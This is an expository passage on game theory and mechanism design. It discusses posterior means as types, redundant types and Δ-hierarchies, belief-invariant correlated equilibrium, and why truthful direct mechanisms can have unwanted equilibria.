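A signal may also contain information that affects another player's payoff. Suppose each of two bidders for a painting observes a private part x_i, such as how well the painting would suit their house, and a common part y_i, such as evidence that it is genuine. The painting is worth

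theta_i = x_i + y_1 + y_2

to bidder i. Jehiel and Moldovanu study an example of this form with signals that are independent across bidders. The common parts add equally to both values, so the painting should go to the bidder with the higher x_i. But bidder 1's posterior mean is x_1 + y_1 plus a constant, the expected value of y_2.

Suppose x_2 = 20. The painting should go to bidder 1 if bidder 1's signal is (x_1, y_1) = (30, 20), and to bidder 2 if it is (10, 40). The posterior mean is the same in both cases. If a report r wins with probability G(r), bidder 1's expected payoff is

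G(r) × (x_1 + y_1) + K(r),

where K(r) is the expected contribution of y_2 when bidder 1 wins, minus the expected payment. Independence ensures that K(r) doesn't depend on bidder 1's true signal. Bidder 1 therefore ranks every possible report in the same way after either signal. If x_2 is uniform between 0 and 40, the efficient rule would have bidder 1 win with probability 3/4 after (30, 20) and 1/4 after (10, 40), but incentive compatibility forces these probabilities to be equal except at ties.

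The problem remains even when one bidder's information has little effect on the other's value. If y_j adds b × y_j to the other bidder's value, bidder 1's behaviour depends on x_1 + y_1, while efficiency depends on x_1 + (1 − b) × y_1. These agree only when b is zero, although the efficiency loss is small when b is small.

Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem covers agents who have a separate signal about each alternative. Suppose a region is choosing between an airport and a railway. Each unit of an agent's airport signal s_A adds 1 to the agent's payoff from the airport and 3 to the total payoff from it. Each unit of the railway signal s_B adds 1 to the agent's payoff from the railway and 2 to the total. The agent's behaviour depends only on s_A − s_B, but the efficient choice depends on 3s_A − 2s_B. Signals of (10, 10) and (20, 20) therefore lead to the same behaviour, although the first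 adds 10 to the airport's advantage in total payoff and the second adds 20.

Efficiency is possible only under a *congruence condition*, which requires the ratio of the signals' effects on the agent's own payoff to equal the ratio of their effects on the total payoff. This holds if signals affect only their owners or affect everyone equally, but otherwise only by coincidence. When each agent's signal is a single number, an inequality is enough. An efficient mechanism then exists, even with correlated signals, if ranking the alternatives by the signal's effect on the agent's own payoff gives the same order as ranking them by its effect on the total payoff.

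Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that a signal is easy to summarise in one number when a player cares about only two outcomes, such as winning and losing. With more outcomes, the right summary depends on the mechanism, so the modeller cannot choose it in advance. They also suspect that correlation between signals would make efficiency possible in some cases. For example, if y_1 contained information about bidder 2's signal, a side bet might separate (30, 20) from (10, 40), subject to the objections above.

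### When posterior means are still enough

Independence is sufficient for using posterior means as types, but a weaker condition also works. It has two parts, which must hold for every player i:

1. Given s_i, player i's beliefs about the others' posterior means depend on s_i only through m_i.
2. The expected value of theta_i given everyone's signals depends on those signals only through the posterior means, so we can write it as w_i(m_1, …, m_n).

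Suppose the other players choose their actions according to their posterior means. The second part lets us replace theta_i with w_i, and the first lets us replace s_i with m_i, so player i's expected payoff is

E[f_i + g_i × w_i(m_1, …, m_n) | m_i].

Two signals with the same posterior mean therefore have the same best replies, and any equilibrium of the model with posterior means as types is also an equilibrium of the original. The original may have other equilibria, because signals can be correlated in ways that the posterior means do not capture, as with redundant types.

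The payoff now contains w_i, so we can no longer treat theta_i as equal to m_i. Myerson gives a case with "revision effects", in which bidders have independent estimates and would revise them after learning another bidder's estimate. Suppose there are two bidders, each estimate is 40 or 80 with equal probability, and a bidder who learns that the other's estimate is m_j changes their own by (m_j − 60)/2. Both parts of the condition hold, with w_i = m_i + (m_j − 60)/2. A bidder with an estimate of 80 who beats a rival with an estimate of 40 gets a painting worth 70. A model in which type 80 knew the painting was worth 80 would overstate the gain from winning.

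The condition also holds whenever each posterior mean comes from only one signal, as in Myerson's example with values of 10 and 100, or when each player sees a single normally distributed signal. Correlation alone therefore causes no problem, as long as the model keeps the joint distribution of the posterior means. Signals A and B violate the first part of the condition because they lead to the same mean but different beliefs. The painting with private and common parts violates the second part because its value to bidder 2 depends on y_1, not only on bidder 1's posterior mean.

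When the condition fails, the type should be a pair, the posterior mean and the belief about other players. Signal A becomes (50, 2/3) and signal B becomes (50, 1/3). *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2025) similarly treats a signal about others as part of an agent's private information, so a mechanism should let the agent's strategy depend on both parts.

Yan also shows that such signals make a fixed outcome rule harder to implement if the rule depends only on what agents know about their own preferences, because the incentive-compatibility inequality must hold after each signal about the others, not just on average. The seller who used the bet on low benefited from the buyer's information about the rival because the seller's rule also made the sale depend on the buyer's belief.

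In general, the belief in the pair must cover the other players' unknown quantities as well as their types. For instance, bidder 1's belief about theta_2 distinguishes (30, 20) from (10, 40). Because the other players' types are also pairs, each player's belief includes beliefs about the others' beliefs, and the label can become the full belief hierarchy that modellers hoped to avoid.

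## When signals with the same beliefs still change what players can do

Even a type that lists a player's whole belief hierarchy can leave out information that matters for equilibrium. Types that share a hierarchy are called redundant, and merging them may remove equilibria.

### A coin toss that both players see

Ann and Bob are each going to either a concert or a football match and can't contact each other. If both go to the concert, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to the match, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0. This game, the Battle of the Sexes, has two equilibria in which they always meet and a mixed one in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium they miss each other with probability 5/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3.

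Suppose both players see the same coin toss first. They can go to the concert after heads and to the match after tails. This is an equilibrium because neither wants to be alone, and each has an expected payoff of 3/2.

The coin is unrelated to the payoffs, so heads and tails lead to the same posterior means, and the reduced model merges them into one type. Ann and Bob then have to randomise independently. If each went to the concert half the time, they would miss each other half the time, so no equilibrium of the reduced model reproduces the outcome with the coin. The equivalence proof doesn't apply because it assumes independent signals, and Ann and Bob see the same coin.

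A modeller can merge the redundant types heads and tails and still recover the lost outcome by using *correlated equilibrium*, which Forges (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, traces to a 1974 paper by Robert Aumann. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside source, such as the coin, sends the players messages that may be correlated, and each player's response must be a best reply to the others' responses. Ely and Pęski point out that redundant types that only help players correlate their actions with each other change neither the set of correlated equilibria nor which actions are rationalizable.

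### Two coins that together reveal the state

Ely and Pęski's own example is harder to repair. An unknown state theta is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is the same for both players, so theta_1 = theta_2 = theta. Each player chooses a, b or c. Action c always pays 0. If both players choose a or b, each gets 1 when their actions match in state +1 or differ in state −1. In every other case, a player who chooses a or b loses 10.

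Each player privately sees one of two fair coins. The state theta is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. If t_i is +1 when player i sees heads and −1 for tails, then theta = t_1 × t_2.

Whether a player sees heads or tails, they think the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, and therefore that the two states are equally likely. Every type has a posterior mean of 0, knows that the other player does too, and so on. Heads and tails therefore lead to the same belief hierarchy.

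Suppose each player chooses a after heads and b after tails. Their coins match exactly when the state is +1, so they choose the same action in state +1 and different actions in state −1. Both players always earn 1. This is an equilibrium because a player who swapped a and b would always lose 10, and one who switched to c would earn 0. In another equilibrium both players choose b after heads and a after tails, and in a third they always choose c. All three actions are therefore rationalizable for every type.

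The payoffs are affine in the state. Player i gets:

| Player i's action | Other chooses a | Other chooses b | Other chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −4.5 + 5.5 × theta | −4.5 − 5.5 × theta | −10 |
| **b** | −4.5 − 5.5 × theta | −4.5 + 5.5 × theta | −10 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reduced model gives each player one type and sets theta to 0. A player who chooses a or b then gets −4.5 or −10, so c strictly dominates both. The reduced model is dominance-solvable with a payoff of 0, although both players can earn 1 in the original.

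Affine payoffs alone therefore don't make the reduction safe. With only two states, every payoff function is affine, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Assuming affine payoffs therefore excludes nothing here.

Merging the types is enough to cause the problem, even if the model leaves theta uncertain. A single type who thinks the states are equally likely also expects −4.5 from a or b when the other player chooses a or b. A public coin toss unrelated to theta would not help, because the expected payoff would still be −4.5 whichever side came up. In the merged model's only correlated equilibrium, both players choose c.

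### Information that neither player has alone

The earlier derivation of the reduced model replaced E[g_i × theta_i | s_i] with E[g_i] × E[theta_i | s_i]. When the players coordinate, g_i is 5.5 if they choose the same action and −5.5 if they don't, so g_i = 5.5 × theta. Then g_i × theta is always 5.5, and the expected payoff is −4.5 + 5.5 = 1. But g_i and theta each average 0, so the product of their averages is 0, which gives an expected payoff of −4.5.

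This failure is easy to overlook because the two coins and the state are pairwise independent, so a modeller who checked the variables two at a time would find no correlation. The coins are informative about the state only in combination. The first part of the weaker condition for using posterior means as types holds, because each player knows that the other's posterior mean is 0, but the second part fails, because the expected value of theta given both signals is t_1 × t_2, which the posterior means don't determine.

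The information doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the coins indicate the state correctly with probability q. The belief hierarchies are the same as before for every q, but the players now expect

q − 10 × (1 − q) = 11q − 10

from coordinating. If q is 0.95, they expect 0.45 and can coordinate in equilibrium. If q is 0.9, they would expect −0.1, and c is the only rationalizable action. Two models can therefore have the same hierarchies and differ only in q, which determines whether a and b are worth the risk.

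In another of Ely and Pęski's examples, each player's type is a number between −1 and 1, which we can picture as a needle's deflection to the left or right. Both needles always move by the same distance, and the state is +1 if they move in the same direction. However small the deflection, the players can use its direction to coordinate, so all three actions are rationalizable. At a deflection of exactly 0 there is no direction to use, and only c is rationalizable. A player's belief about the state and the other's type changes continuously as the deflection shrinks to 0, but the set of rationalizable actions drops from three to one at 0.

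The universal type space doesn't solve the problem, because it contains exactly one type for each hierarchy. Ely and Pęski explain that the modeller therefore can't choose what a player would believe about the state after learning the other's hierarchy. Both coin types correspond to the same universal type, who learns nothing about the state from the other player's hierarchy and so chooses c.

Ely and Pęski make the point more strongly with a game in which the universal type space rules out certain actions for every hierarchy. Two of the four actions work like a and b above, except that correct coordination gives a payoff of 0 and anything else gives −9. The other two are opposite bets on what the other player does, each of which wins or loses 1. A player who chooses between the bets at random can guarantee an average payoff of 0, so trying to coordinate is worthwhile only if it is certain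 to succeed.

Even then, a player who thought one state more likely than the other would prefer one of the bets, because the other player's action would be correlated with the state. So coordinating can be rational only for players who think the states are equally likely and are certain that the other player does too. Repeating the argument leaves only players for whom it is common knowledge that the states are equally likely. In the universal type space, each player has only one such type, who cannot vary their action with the state, so coordination fails. A modeller who considered every belief hierarchy would therefore miss the equilibrium that exists with two coins, in which each player chooses one coordinating action after heads and the other after tails.

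### Beliefs about conditional beliefs

Ely and Pęski solve this by putting more information into the type. They replace the ordinary first-order belief with the player's expectations about a *conditional belief*, which is what the player would believe about the state after learning the other player's type.

| Information | Ordinary belief that theta = +1 | Belief that theta = +1 after learning the other's type |
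|---|---|---|
| **Two coins** | 1/2 | 1 or 0, equally likely |
| **Two coins with q = 0.95** | 1/2 | 0.95 or 0.05, equally likely |
| **One type each** | 1/2 | 1/2 for certain |

A second-order belief is a joint distribution over the player's own conditional belief and the other player's new first-order belief, and higher orders are defined the same way. Ely and Pęski call the whole sequence a *Δ-hierarchy*, after the symbol for a set of probability distributions.

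They prove that in two-player games, two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if they have the same Δ-hierarchy. The theorem concerns *interim rationalizability*, under which a player may expect the other's action to depend on the other's type but not on the state in any further way. (Interim correlated rationalizability, from the 2007 paper of that name by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, drops this restriction, which is why ordinary hierarchies are enough for it.)

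To prove that types with different Δ-hierarchies can behave differently, Ely and Pęski construct a game containing an optional bet. One of the types can rationally accept the bet and the other can't. The proof of the converse works with a player's expected payoff given both players' types. If the payoffs are affine, this is

f_i(a) + g_i(a) × E[theta_i | t_1, t_2],

so it depends on the conditional belief only through its mean. For affine games, a modeller can therefore replace each conditional belief with a conditional mean. Players with two perfect coins expect this mean to be +1 or −1 with equal probability, while those with one type each expect it to be 0. The modeller doesn't have to give up means altogether, but has to take them after combining the players' information.

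Heads and tails have the same Δ-hierarchy, which is reasonable because they have the same rationalizable actions in every game. But players would again be unable to coordinate in a model with only one type for each Δ-hierarchy. So when Ely and Pęski turn Δ-hierarchies back into an ordinary type space, they give each type a second label, which is the belief about the state that the other player would have after learning that type.

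One might instead treat the coins as additional unknown quantities. A player who sees heads and one who sees tails then have different first-order beliefs, because they disagree about a coin. *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information* (Liu 2009) shows that, under a mild condition, a similar extension turns any model with redundant types into one without them. Ely and Pęski object that beliefs about payoff-irrelevant events such as coin tosses have meaning only within a particular model. Such beliefs also distinguish types that behave alike in every game, such as the heads and tails types here.

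A Δ-hierarchy doesn't determine behaviour in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, even with two players. In Ann and Bob's game there is only one state, so all types have the same Δ-hierarchy with or without the coin, but the coin adds an equilibrium. With three or more players, there are several ways to define interim rationalizability, depending on whether a player may expect the others to share a randomising device or exchange information. Ely and Pęski conjecture that each definition needs a different kind of hierarchy.

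### Separating the beliefs from the correlation

The other solution is to keep ordinary hierarchies as types and change the definition of equilibrium. Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, proves that every model splits into two unique parts. One is a *non-redundant* model, in which different types always have different belief hierarchies. The other is a correlating device that is "individually uninformative", meaning that no player learns anything new about the state or the other players' types from their own message alone.

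In the two-coin game, the non-redundant model has one type for each player and two equally likely states. The device is a pair of coins, one shown to each player, that match in state +1 and differ in state −1. Each player sees heads half the time in either state, and so learns nothing about the state from their own coin alone. For Ann and Bob, the non-redundant model is the game without a coin, and the device is the coin toss they both see.

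The modeller can now discard the device and allow for every possible device in the solution concept. Imagine a mediator who knows the types and the state and privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator's rule is a *belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium* if it meets two conditions. The first is obedience, which requires that no player gains by replacing a recommended action a_i with another action b_i:

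E[u_i(a_i, a_−i, theta) | t_i, a_i] ≥ E[u_i(b_i, a_−i, theta) | t_i, a_i].

The second is belief-invariance, which requires that the probability of each recommendation to player i depends only on player i's type:

P(a_i | t_i, t_−i, theta) = P(a_i | t_i).

In the non-redundant version of Ely and Pęski's game, the mediator can recommend (a, a) or (b, b) with equal probability in state +1, and (a, b) or (b, a) with equal probability in state −1. Each player receives each recommendation half the time in both states, so the rule is belief-invariant. It is obedient because following it always gives each player 1, the highest payoff in the game. The mediator could also recommend that both players choose c, or use each rule some of the time. The players' average payoff can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, although the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium gives them 0.

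Without the second condition, the rule would be a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, use a version of this concept to describe every outcome that can arise when players may observe additional signals of any kind. Suppose a single player guesses the state and wins 1 for being right. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the player can win every time, because the additional signal may reveal the state. If the equilibrium must also be belief-invariant, the player can average only 1/2, because the recommendation gives no information about the state.

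Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, call a game combined with an individually uninformative device an *elaboration* of that game. As they present Liu's result, a rule is a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium of the game if and only if some elaboration has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with the same joint distribution of actions, types and states.

The argument in one direction resembles the revelation principle. Given a belief-invariant rule, the device sends each player their recommended action as a message. Following the message is an equilibrium of the elaboration because the rule is obedient.

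In the other direction, we start with an equilibrium of an elaboration and average over the device's messages. A player's action depends only on their own type and message, and the message gives them no new information about the other players' types or the state, so the averaged rule is belief-invariant. Each action was a best reply after every message that led to it, so it remains a best reply for a player who knows only their type and the recommended action.

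A particular original model may not allow every belief-invariant equilibrium. If the players have no coins, for example, they can't coordinate, and the only equilibrium is the one in which both choose c. Belief-invariant equilibrium covers every device the players might have, so it suits a modeller who doesn't know which one they have. A modeller who knows that they have two coins, or none, gets a more precise prediction by keeping that information in the model.

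Even so, redundant types can be safely merged under belief-invariant equilibrium, because a game and all its elaborations have the same outcomes under this concept. Morris and Ui also use it to study which predictions survive small errors in the modeller's description of beliefs.

The second step of the posterior-mean reduction is still unsafe. If the modeller merges heads and tails and also sets theta to 0, c strictly dominates a and b, so no mediator can persuade the players to choose anything else. The merged model must leave theta uncertain so that the mediator's recommendations can vary with it.

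### Earlier definitions and the choice of types

There are several ways to extend correlated equilibrium to games with private information, and Liu's use of it builds on a long discussion of which to choose. *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete informations* (Forges 1993) surveyed four definitions from the literature and showed that they aren't equivalent, but become so if the model no longer fixes the players' types in advance. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges 2006) re-examined some of these definitions because of a mistake in the 1993 paper.

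Forges, in 2006, and Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya, in 2010, made belief-invariance an explicit condition, but they allowed recommendations to depend only on the players' types, not separately on the state. In Ely and Pęski's game with two coins, the mediator can work out the state from the types and recommend the right actions. If each player has only one type, the types contain no information about the state, so only c is possible. Merging heads and tails therefore still loses outcomes unless the mediator may also use the state.

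The two-coin and one-type structures also differ under the garblings that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya later used to compare information structures. A garbling that ignores the coins turns the first structure into the second, but no garbling does the reverse, because it would have to produce information about the state from signals that contain none. Liu's device doesn't have this limit because its messages can depend directly on the state.

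*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* also leaves correlating devices out of the types and allows for them in the solution concept. One advantage is that an equilibrium exists even with uncountably many types. The paper calls an information structure *simple* if each player has finitely many types and no two types of a player have the same first-order belief. It proves that simple structures come arbitrarily close to any information structure, where two structures are close if their equilibrium outcomes are close.

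If theta can only be +1 or −1, a player with posterior mean m assigns probability (1 + m)/2 to +1, so the posterior mean determines the first-order belief. In a simple structure with two states, each type therefore has its own posterior mean, which the modeller can use as the type's label. The modeller still has to specify the joint distribution of these labels and theta, because that distribution determines what each player believes about the others.

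## Why a truthful direct mechanism can have unwanted equilibria

The revelation principle guarantees that a direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium, but the direct mechanism may also have equilibria that the original mechanism lacked. This can happen because the step described earlier deletes every message that no type sends in the chosen equilibrium. If sending one of those messages was the only profitable deviation from some bad combination of strategies, that combination becomes an equilibrium once the message is deleted.

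### An objection that nobody needs to raise

Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with two agents who share two goods. The goods can be divided in two ways, X and Y, and agent 2 prefers Y. Agent 1 is equally likely to be fussy, preferring X, or easy-going, indifferent between X and Y. The planner wants X if agent 1 is fussy and Y if agent 1 is easy-going, because Y then benefits agent 2 without making agent 1 worse off.

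In the direct mechanism, agent 1 reports a type and agent 2, who has only one type, has nothing to report. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is agent 1 claiming to be fussy every time, because the easy-going type loses nothing by it. Agent 2 would then always get X. Supposing that players allow for one another's mistakes, as game theorists often do to rule out implausible equilibria, doesn't help here, because agent 2 has only one message and so cannot make a mistake.

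Suppose the planner lets agent 2 object, which swaps the two divisions:

| | Agent 2 accepts | Agent 2 objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 reports "fussy"** | X | Y |
| **Agent 1 reports "easy-going"** | Y | X |

If agent 1 always claims to be fussy, agent 2 now gains by objecting. A fussy agent 1 then does better by claiming to be easy-going, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Two pure-strategy equilibria remain. In one, agent 1 is honest and agent 2 accepts. In the other, agent 1 reports the opposite of the truth and agent 2 objects. Both always produce the division the planner wants.

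In the equilibrium where agent 1 is honest, agent 2 never objects. Applying the revelation principle to this equilibrium therefore gives a direct mechanism without the option to object. This is the mechanism we started with, and it still has the bad equilibrium.

Palfrey and Srivastava consider only pure strategies, and the objection does not rule out every unwanted equilibrium in mixed strategies. When agent 1 is honest, agent 2 gets X half the time and Y half the time, whether or not agent 2 objects. So in another equilibrium, agent 2 objects at random a quarter of the time, and the planner gets the wrong division a quarter of the time.

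### Lying as a second dominant strategy

This problem can arise even when players have dominant strategies, as Repullo (1985) shows in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the others will do. But as in Gibbard's theorem, a dominant strategy here only has to do at least as well as every alternative.

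In Repullo's example, two agents are each type 0 or type 1. The planner wants outcome a if both are type 0, b if only agent 2 is type 1, c if only agent 1 is type 1, and d if both are type 1. Each agent can send the message 0, 1 or E:

| | Agent 2 sends 0 | Agent 2 sends 1 | Agent 2 sends E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sends 0** | a | b | b |
| **Agent 1 sends 1** | c | d | c |
| **Agent 1 sends E** | c | b | a |

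If agent 1 is type 0, outcomes b and d are worth 4 to agent 1, and a and c are worth 2. Agent 1's message then affects its payoff only if agent 2 sends E, when sending 0 gives agent 1 a payoff of 4 and any other message gives 2. Sending 0 is therefore the only dominant strategy. It is also the only dominant strategy for agent 2 when type 0, who values c and d at 4 and the other outcomes at 2. For type 1 of either agent, the only dominant strategy is to send 1, so neither agent sends E when both play their dominant strategies.

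Applying the revelation principle therefore removes E. Without E, a type-0 agent gets the same payoff from either report, whatever the other agent reports, so lying also becomes a dominant strategy. If two type-0 agents lie, the outcome is d instead of a.

Dasgupta and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect honesty when it is one of several dominant strategies. But in this example, two type-0 agents have a reason to lie, since each gets 4 from d and 2 from a.

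Repullo traces the problem back to the original mechanism. If two type-0 agents know each other's types, both sending 1 is already a Nash equilibrium of that mechanism, and it leads to d. Repullo proves that when a direct mechanism replaces a mechanism that has dominant strategies, every Nash equilibrium outcome of the direct mechanism is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original. The same is true of Bayesian Nash equilibrium outcomes, whatever the agents' beliefs.

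A truthful report reproduces the agent's dominant message, which does at least as well as every other message, including the unused ones. A best reply in the direct mechanism does at least as well as the truthful report, so it also does at least as well as any unused message.

With dominant strategies, dropping messages can create new dominant strategies but no new equilibria. This guarantee does not extend to ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each message only has to be a best reply to what the others do in that equilibrium. In the example with two divisions, agent 2's acceptance is a best reply if agent 1 is honest, but not if agent 1 always claims to be fussy.

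Incentive compatibility has the same limitation, since it compares honesty with lying only when everyone else is honest. Palfrey and Srivastava credit this observation to Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, whose 1986 paper *Implementation in differential information economies* studied full implementation when agents have different information.

Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) extended that analysis in *Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies*, showing that full implementation in Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires incentive compatibility and a second condition, *Bayesian monotonicity*. Roughly, for every pattern of lies that would change the outcome, the planner must be able to offer some agent an alternative that benefits that agent if the others are lying in this way, but not if everyone is honest. Agent 2's objection is such an alternative. With at least three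 agents, Bayesian monotonicity and a slightly stronger form of incentive compatibility are sufficient.

Repullo concluded that planners should require every Nash or Bayesian equilibrium to give a desirable outcome, even when agents have dominant strategies. However, Palfrey and Srivastava found a rule that a planner can implement in dominant strategies but that no mechanism fully implements in Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

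### A message that leaves only the truth

In an example of Whitmeyer's, an unused message removes every unwanted equilibrium, including the mixed ones. Two agents are each type 0 or type 1, independently and with equal probability. They report their types, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The principal, who designs the mechanism, gets 4 if both are honest, 2 if both lie and 1 if only one lies.

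Honesty is an equilibrium. So is lying, because an agent who expects the other to lie gets 0 from lying and −1 from honesty. In every other equilibrium, each agent is honest with an overall probability of 1/2. They might toss coins, for example, or both might report 0 whatever their types. The principal's expected payoff is then

1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 2.

The direct mechanism is therefore worth 4 to the principal in the truthful equilibrium and 2 in every other.

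Now suppose each agent can also send the message C. An agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other agent is honest | Other agent lies | Other agent sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Be honest** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Lie** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Send C** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

The principal gets 2 if anyone sends C. In the first round of deletion, C strictly dominates lying, because it gives −1/2 where lying gives −1, and 1 where lying gives 0. In the second round, each agent knows that the other will not lie. Honesty then gives 0 and C gives −1/2, whether the other agent is honest or sends C, so honesty strictly dominates C. Only honesty survives, and the principal gets 4.

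Nobody sends C in this equilibrium, so the direct mechanism constructed using the revelation principle omits it. The principal's original game was dominance-solvable, but the new one also has equilibria worth only 2.

She can't solve the problem with a different direct mechanism. To get 4, she needs the outcome to match the true types for every pair of types, so each agent's two types must send different reports. This uses both available reports, leaving none that could lead to an outcome involving C. Every direct mechanism with an equilibrium that gives her 4 is therefore the one above, perhaps with its labels swapped, and also has the equilibria that give her 2.

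An agent's payoff in this example depends on whether the other agent lies, and so on the other agent's type. Whitmeyer also gives a version with *private values*, in which an agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and the agent's own type. Suppose each agent is type 0 with probability 9/10, and the column headings in the table become "other agent reports 0", "reports 1" and "sends C". An honest agent reports 0 nine times in ten and a lying agent reports 1 nine times in ten, so the incentives are almost the same as before. The direct mechanism still has an honest equilibrium and a lying one, and adding C still leaves only the honest one.

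This version also meets both baseline conditions for the posterior-mean reduction, because the types are independent and any payoff is affine in a quantity that takes only two values. The unwanted equilibria therefore come entirely from replacing the original mechanism with a direct one.

### A principle of optimism

How much these equilibria matter depends on how the principal values a mechanism with several. If she expects the best equilibrium, the direct mechanism is worth 4 to her, the same as the mechanism with C. It is worth 3 if she averages the best and worst equilibria, and 2 if she expects the worst.

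Let S be the set of expected payoffs that the principal gets in the various equilibria of a mechanism, and let V(S) be the value she places on it. Whitmeyer makes two assumptions about V:

1. V(S) lies between the lowest and highest payoffs in S.
2. V is continuous, so sets that are close together have similar values. Two sets are close if every payoff in each is near some payoff in the other.

Whitmeyer then proves that restricting the principal to truthful direct mechanisms leaves her no worse off in every environment if and only if V(S) is always the highest payoff in S. The theorem covers environments with finitely many types and outcomes and a common prior that gives every combination of types positive probability. It still holds if we consider only environments with private values and independent types.

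One direction follows from applying the standard proof of the revelation principle to the best equilibrium of any mechanism. The direct mechanism may also have worse equilibria, but these don't matter to a principal who considers only the best one.

For the other direction, suppose the principal values the set of equilibrium payoffs {4, 2} at 3. In the example, the mechanism with C is worth 4 to her, and no direct mechanism has a value close to that. If the best equilibrium of a direct mechanism is worth clearly less than 4, so is the mechanism. If its best equilibrium is worth almost 4, the mechanism must be almost identical to the direct mechanism in the example. An agent who deviates from the lying equilibrium in that example loses 1, so lying remains an equilibrium after a small change to the mechanism. The direct mechanism therefore has equilibria worth about 4 and about 2 and none far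 from both, and by continuity its value is about 3.

The same argument works for any set that the principal values below its highest payoff. Continuity guarantees that some finite set also meets this condition, and Whitmeyer builds an environment with exactly those equilibrium payoffs. For {4, 3, 2}, each agent has three types arranged in a circle and wants to misreport by the same number of steps as the other agent. The principal gets 4 if both move zero steps, 3 if both move one and 2 if both move two. In another equilibrium, both agents mix equally between zero steps and one. Whitmeyer gives the principal 2.5 when only one agent moves, so her average in this equilibrium is 3, which is already in the set.

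The theorem concerns the set of all environments rather than each one separately, so a cautious principal may lose nothing in a particular environment. For example, Whitmeyer shows that a principal who can freely charge and pay the agents can make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no cost.

Optimism may also be reasonable in some cases. In the two-type example, the agents get 0 whether both are honest or both lie, so they have no reason to prefer lying, and honesty may be easier to coordinate on. This argument is much weaker in Repullo's example, where lying doubles the payoff of two type-0 agents.

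### Optimism about the prior

A mechanism's value to the principal may depend on the common prior as well as on which equilibrium is played. If she doesn't know the prior, truthful direct mechanisms are sufficient in every environment only if all the possible priors give each type the same beliefs about the others. Whitmeyer shows that even when this condition holds, sufficiency also requires the principal to judge a mechanism by its best equilibrium under each prior, and then by the prior under which it does best.

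The earlier example of an agent who knows the prior but has no type to report shows why. Suppose the outcome that suits the actual prior is worth 4 to the principal on average and the other outcome is worth 2. If she lets this agent choose, she gets 4 under both priors. A truthful direct mechanism has to choose outcome 0 with some fixed probability q, so it gives her 4q + 2(1 − q) under the prior that outcome 0 suits and 2q + 4(1 − q) under the other. If she judges mechanisms by their payoff under the worst prior, her best choice is q = 1/2, which gives her 3.

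This obstacle disappears if agents report the prior as well as their types. The principal then need not be optimistic about the prior and can even plan for the worst one. But she must still judge mechanisms by their best equilibrium for the revelation principle to hold in every environment.

### Recommendations that leave out the reason

Like Myerson's mediator, a designer who cannot dictate actions can still recommend them. By the *obedience principle*, she can consider only recommendations that players are willing to obey, instead of every possible signal. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that this principle also assumes, optimistically, that players will choose the equilibrium the designer wants.

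Suppose two agents each choose one of two actions. One of the actions is the agent's *target*, which chance determines independently for each agent. Chance also gives one agent the first role and the other the second. The agents know neither their targets nor their roles, and their payoffs are:

| This agent | Other agent | Payoff in the first role | Payoff in the second role | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
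| **On target** | On target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **On target** | Off target | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **Off target** | On target | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Off target** | Off target | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The designer gets 4 if both agents choose their targets, 2 if neither does and 1 if only one does. To get 4, she must tell each agent which action is the target. Since there are only two possible recommendations, they can't also reveal the roles. An agent who doesn't know the roles decides based on the average payoffs, which are the same as in the two-type example. Obeying every recommendation is an equilibrium, but so is doing the opposite of every recommendation.

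If the designer also announces the roles, the agent in the first role prefers the target whatever the other agent does. The agent in the second role can predict this and so prefers the target too, since its payoff is 0 and the alternative's is −1. The only equilibrium is for both to choose their targets.

The announcement doesn't change what either agent should do in the desired equilibrium, so a designer who sends only recommendations would leave it out. Under the same assumptions as for the revelation principle, Whitmeyer proves that the obedience principle holds in every game of incomplete information if and only if the designer values a set of equilibria by the payoff from the best one for the designer.

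### Why pessimism works under complete information

The result is different if the players already know all the payoffs, so that the only use of signals is to help them coordinate. In that case, a designer who judges signals by their worst equilibrium also loses nothing by sending only recommendations.

Signals now contain no information about payoffs, so players can ignore them if they expect everyone else to do so. Every Nash equilibrium of the game therefore remains an equilibrium whatever signals the designer sends, and she cannot guarantee herself more than her payoff in the one that is worst for her. She can guarantee that much by drawing each player's recommendation independently, with the probabilities from any Nash equilibrium, because independent recommendations add no new equilibrium outcomes. In the game with hidden roles, by contrast, an agent cannot ignore an announcement of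 the roles, because it changes which action is best.

Whitmeyer also finds which other attitudes work, assuming that the designer never values signals less when her payoff from every combination of actions rises. They all have the form

V(S) = max{min S, h(max S)},

where h is a continuous, increasing function with h(b) ≤ b, which may also take the value −∞. Setting h(b) = b gives the best payoff and setting h to −∞ gives the worst. Setting h(b) = b − 1 describes a designer who subtracts 1 from the best payoff and compares the result with the worst.

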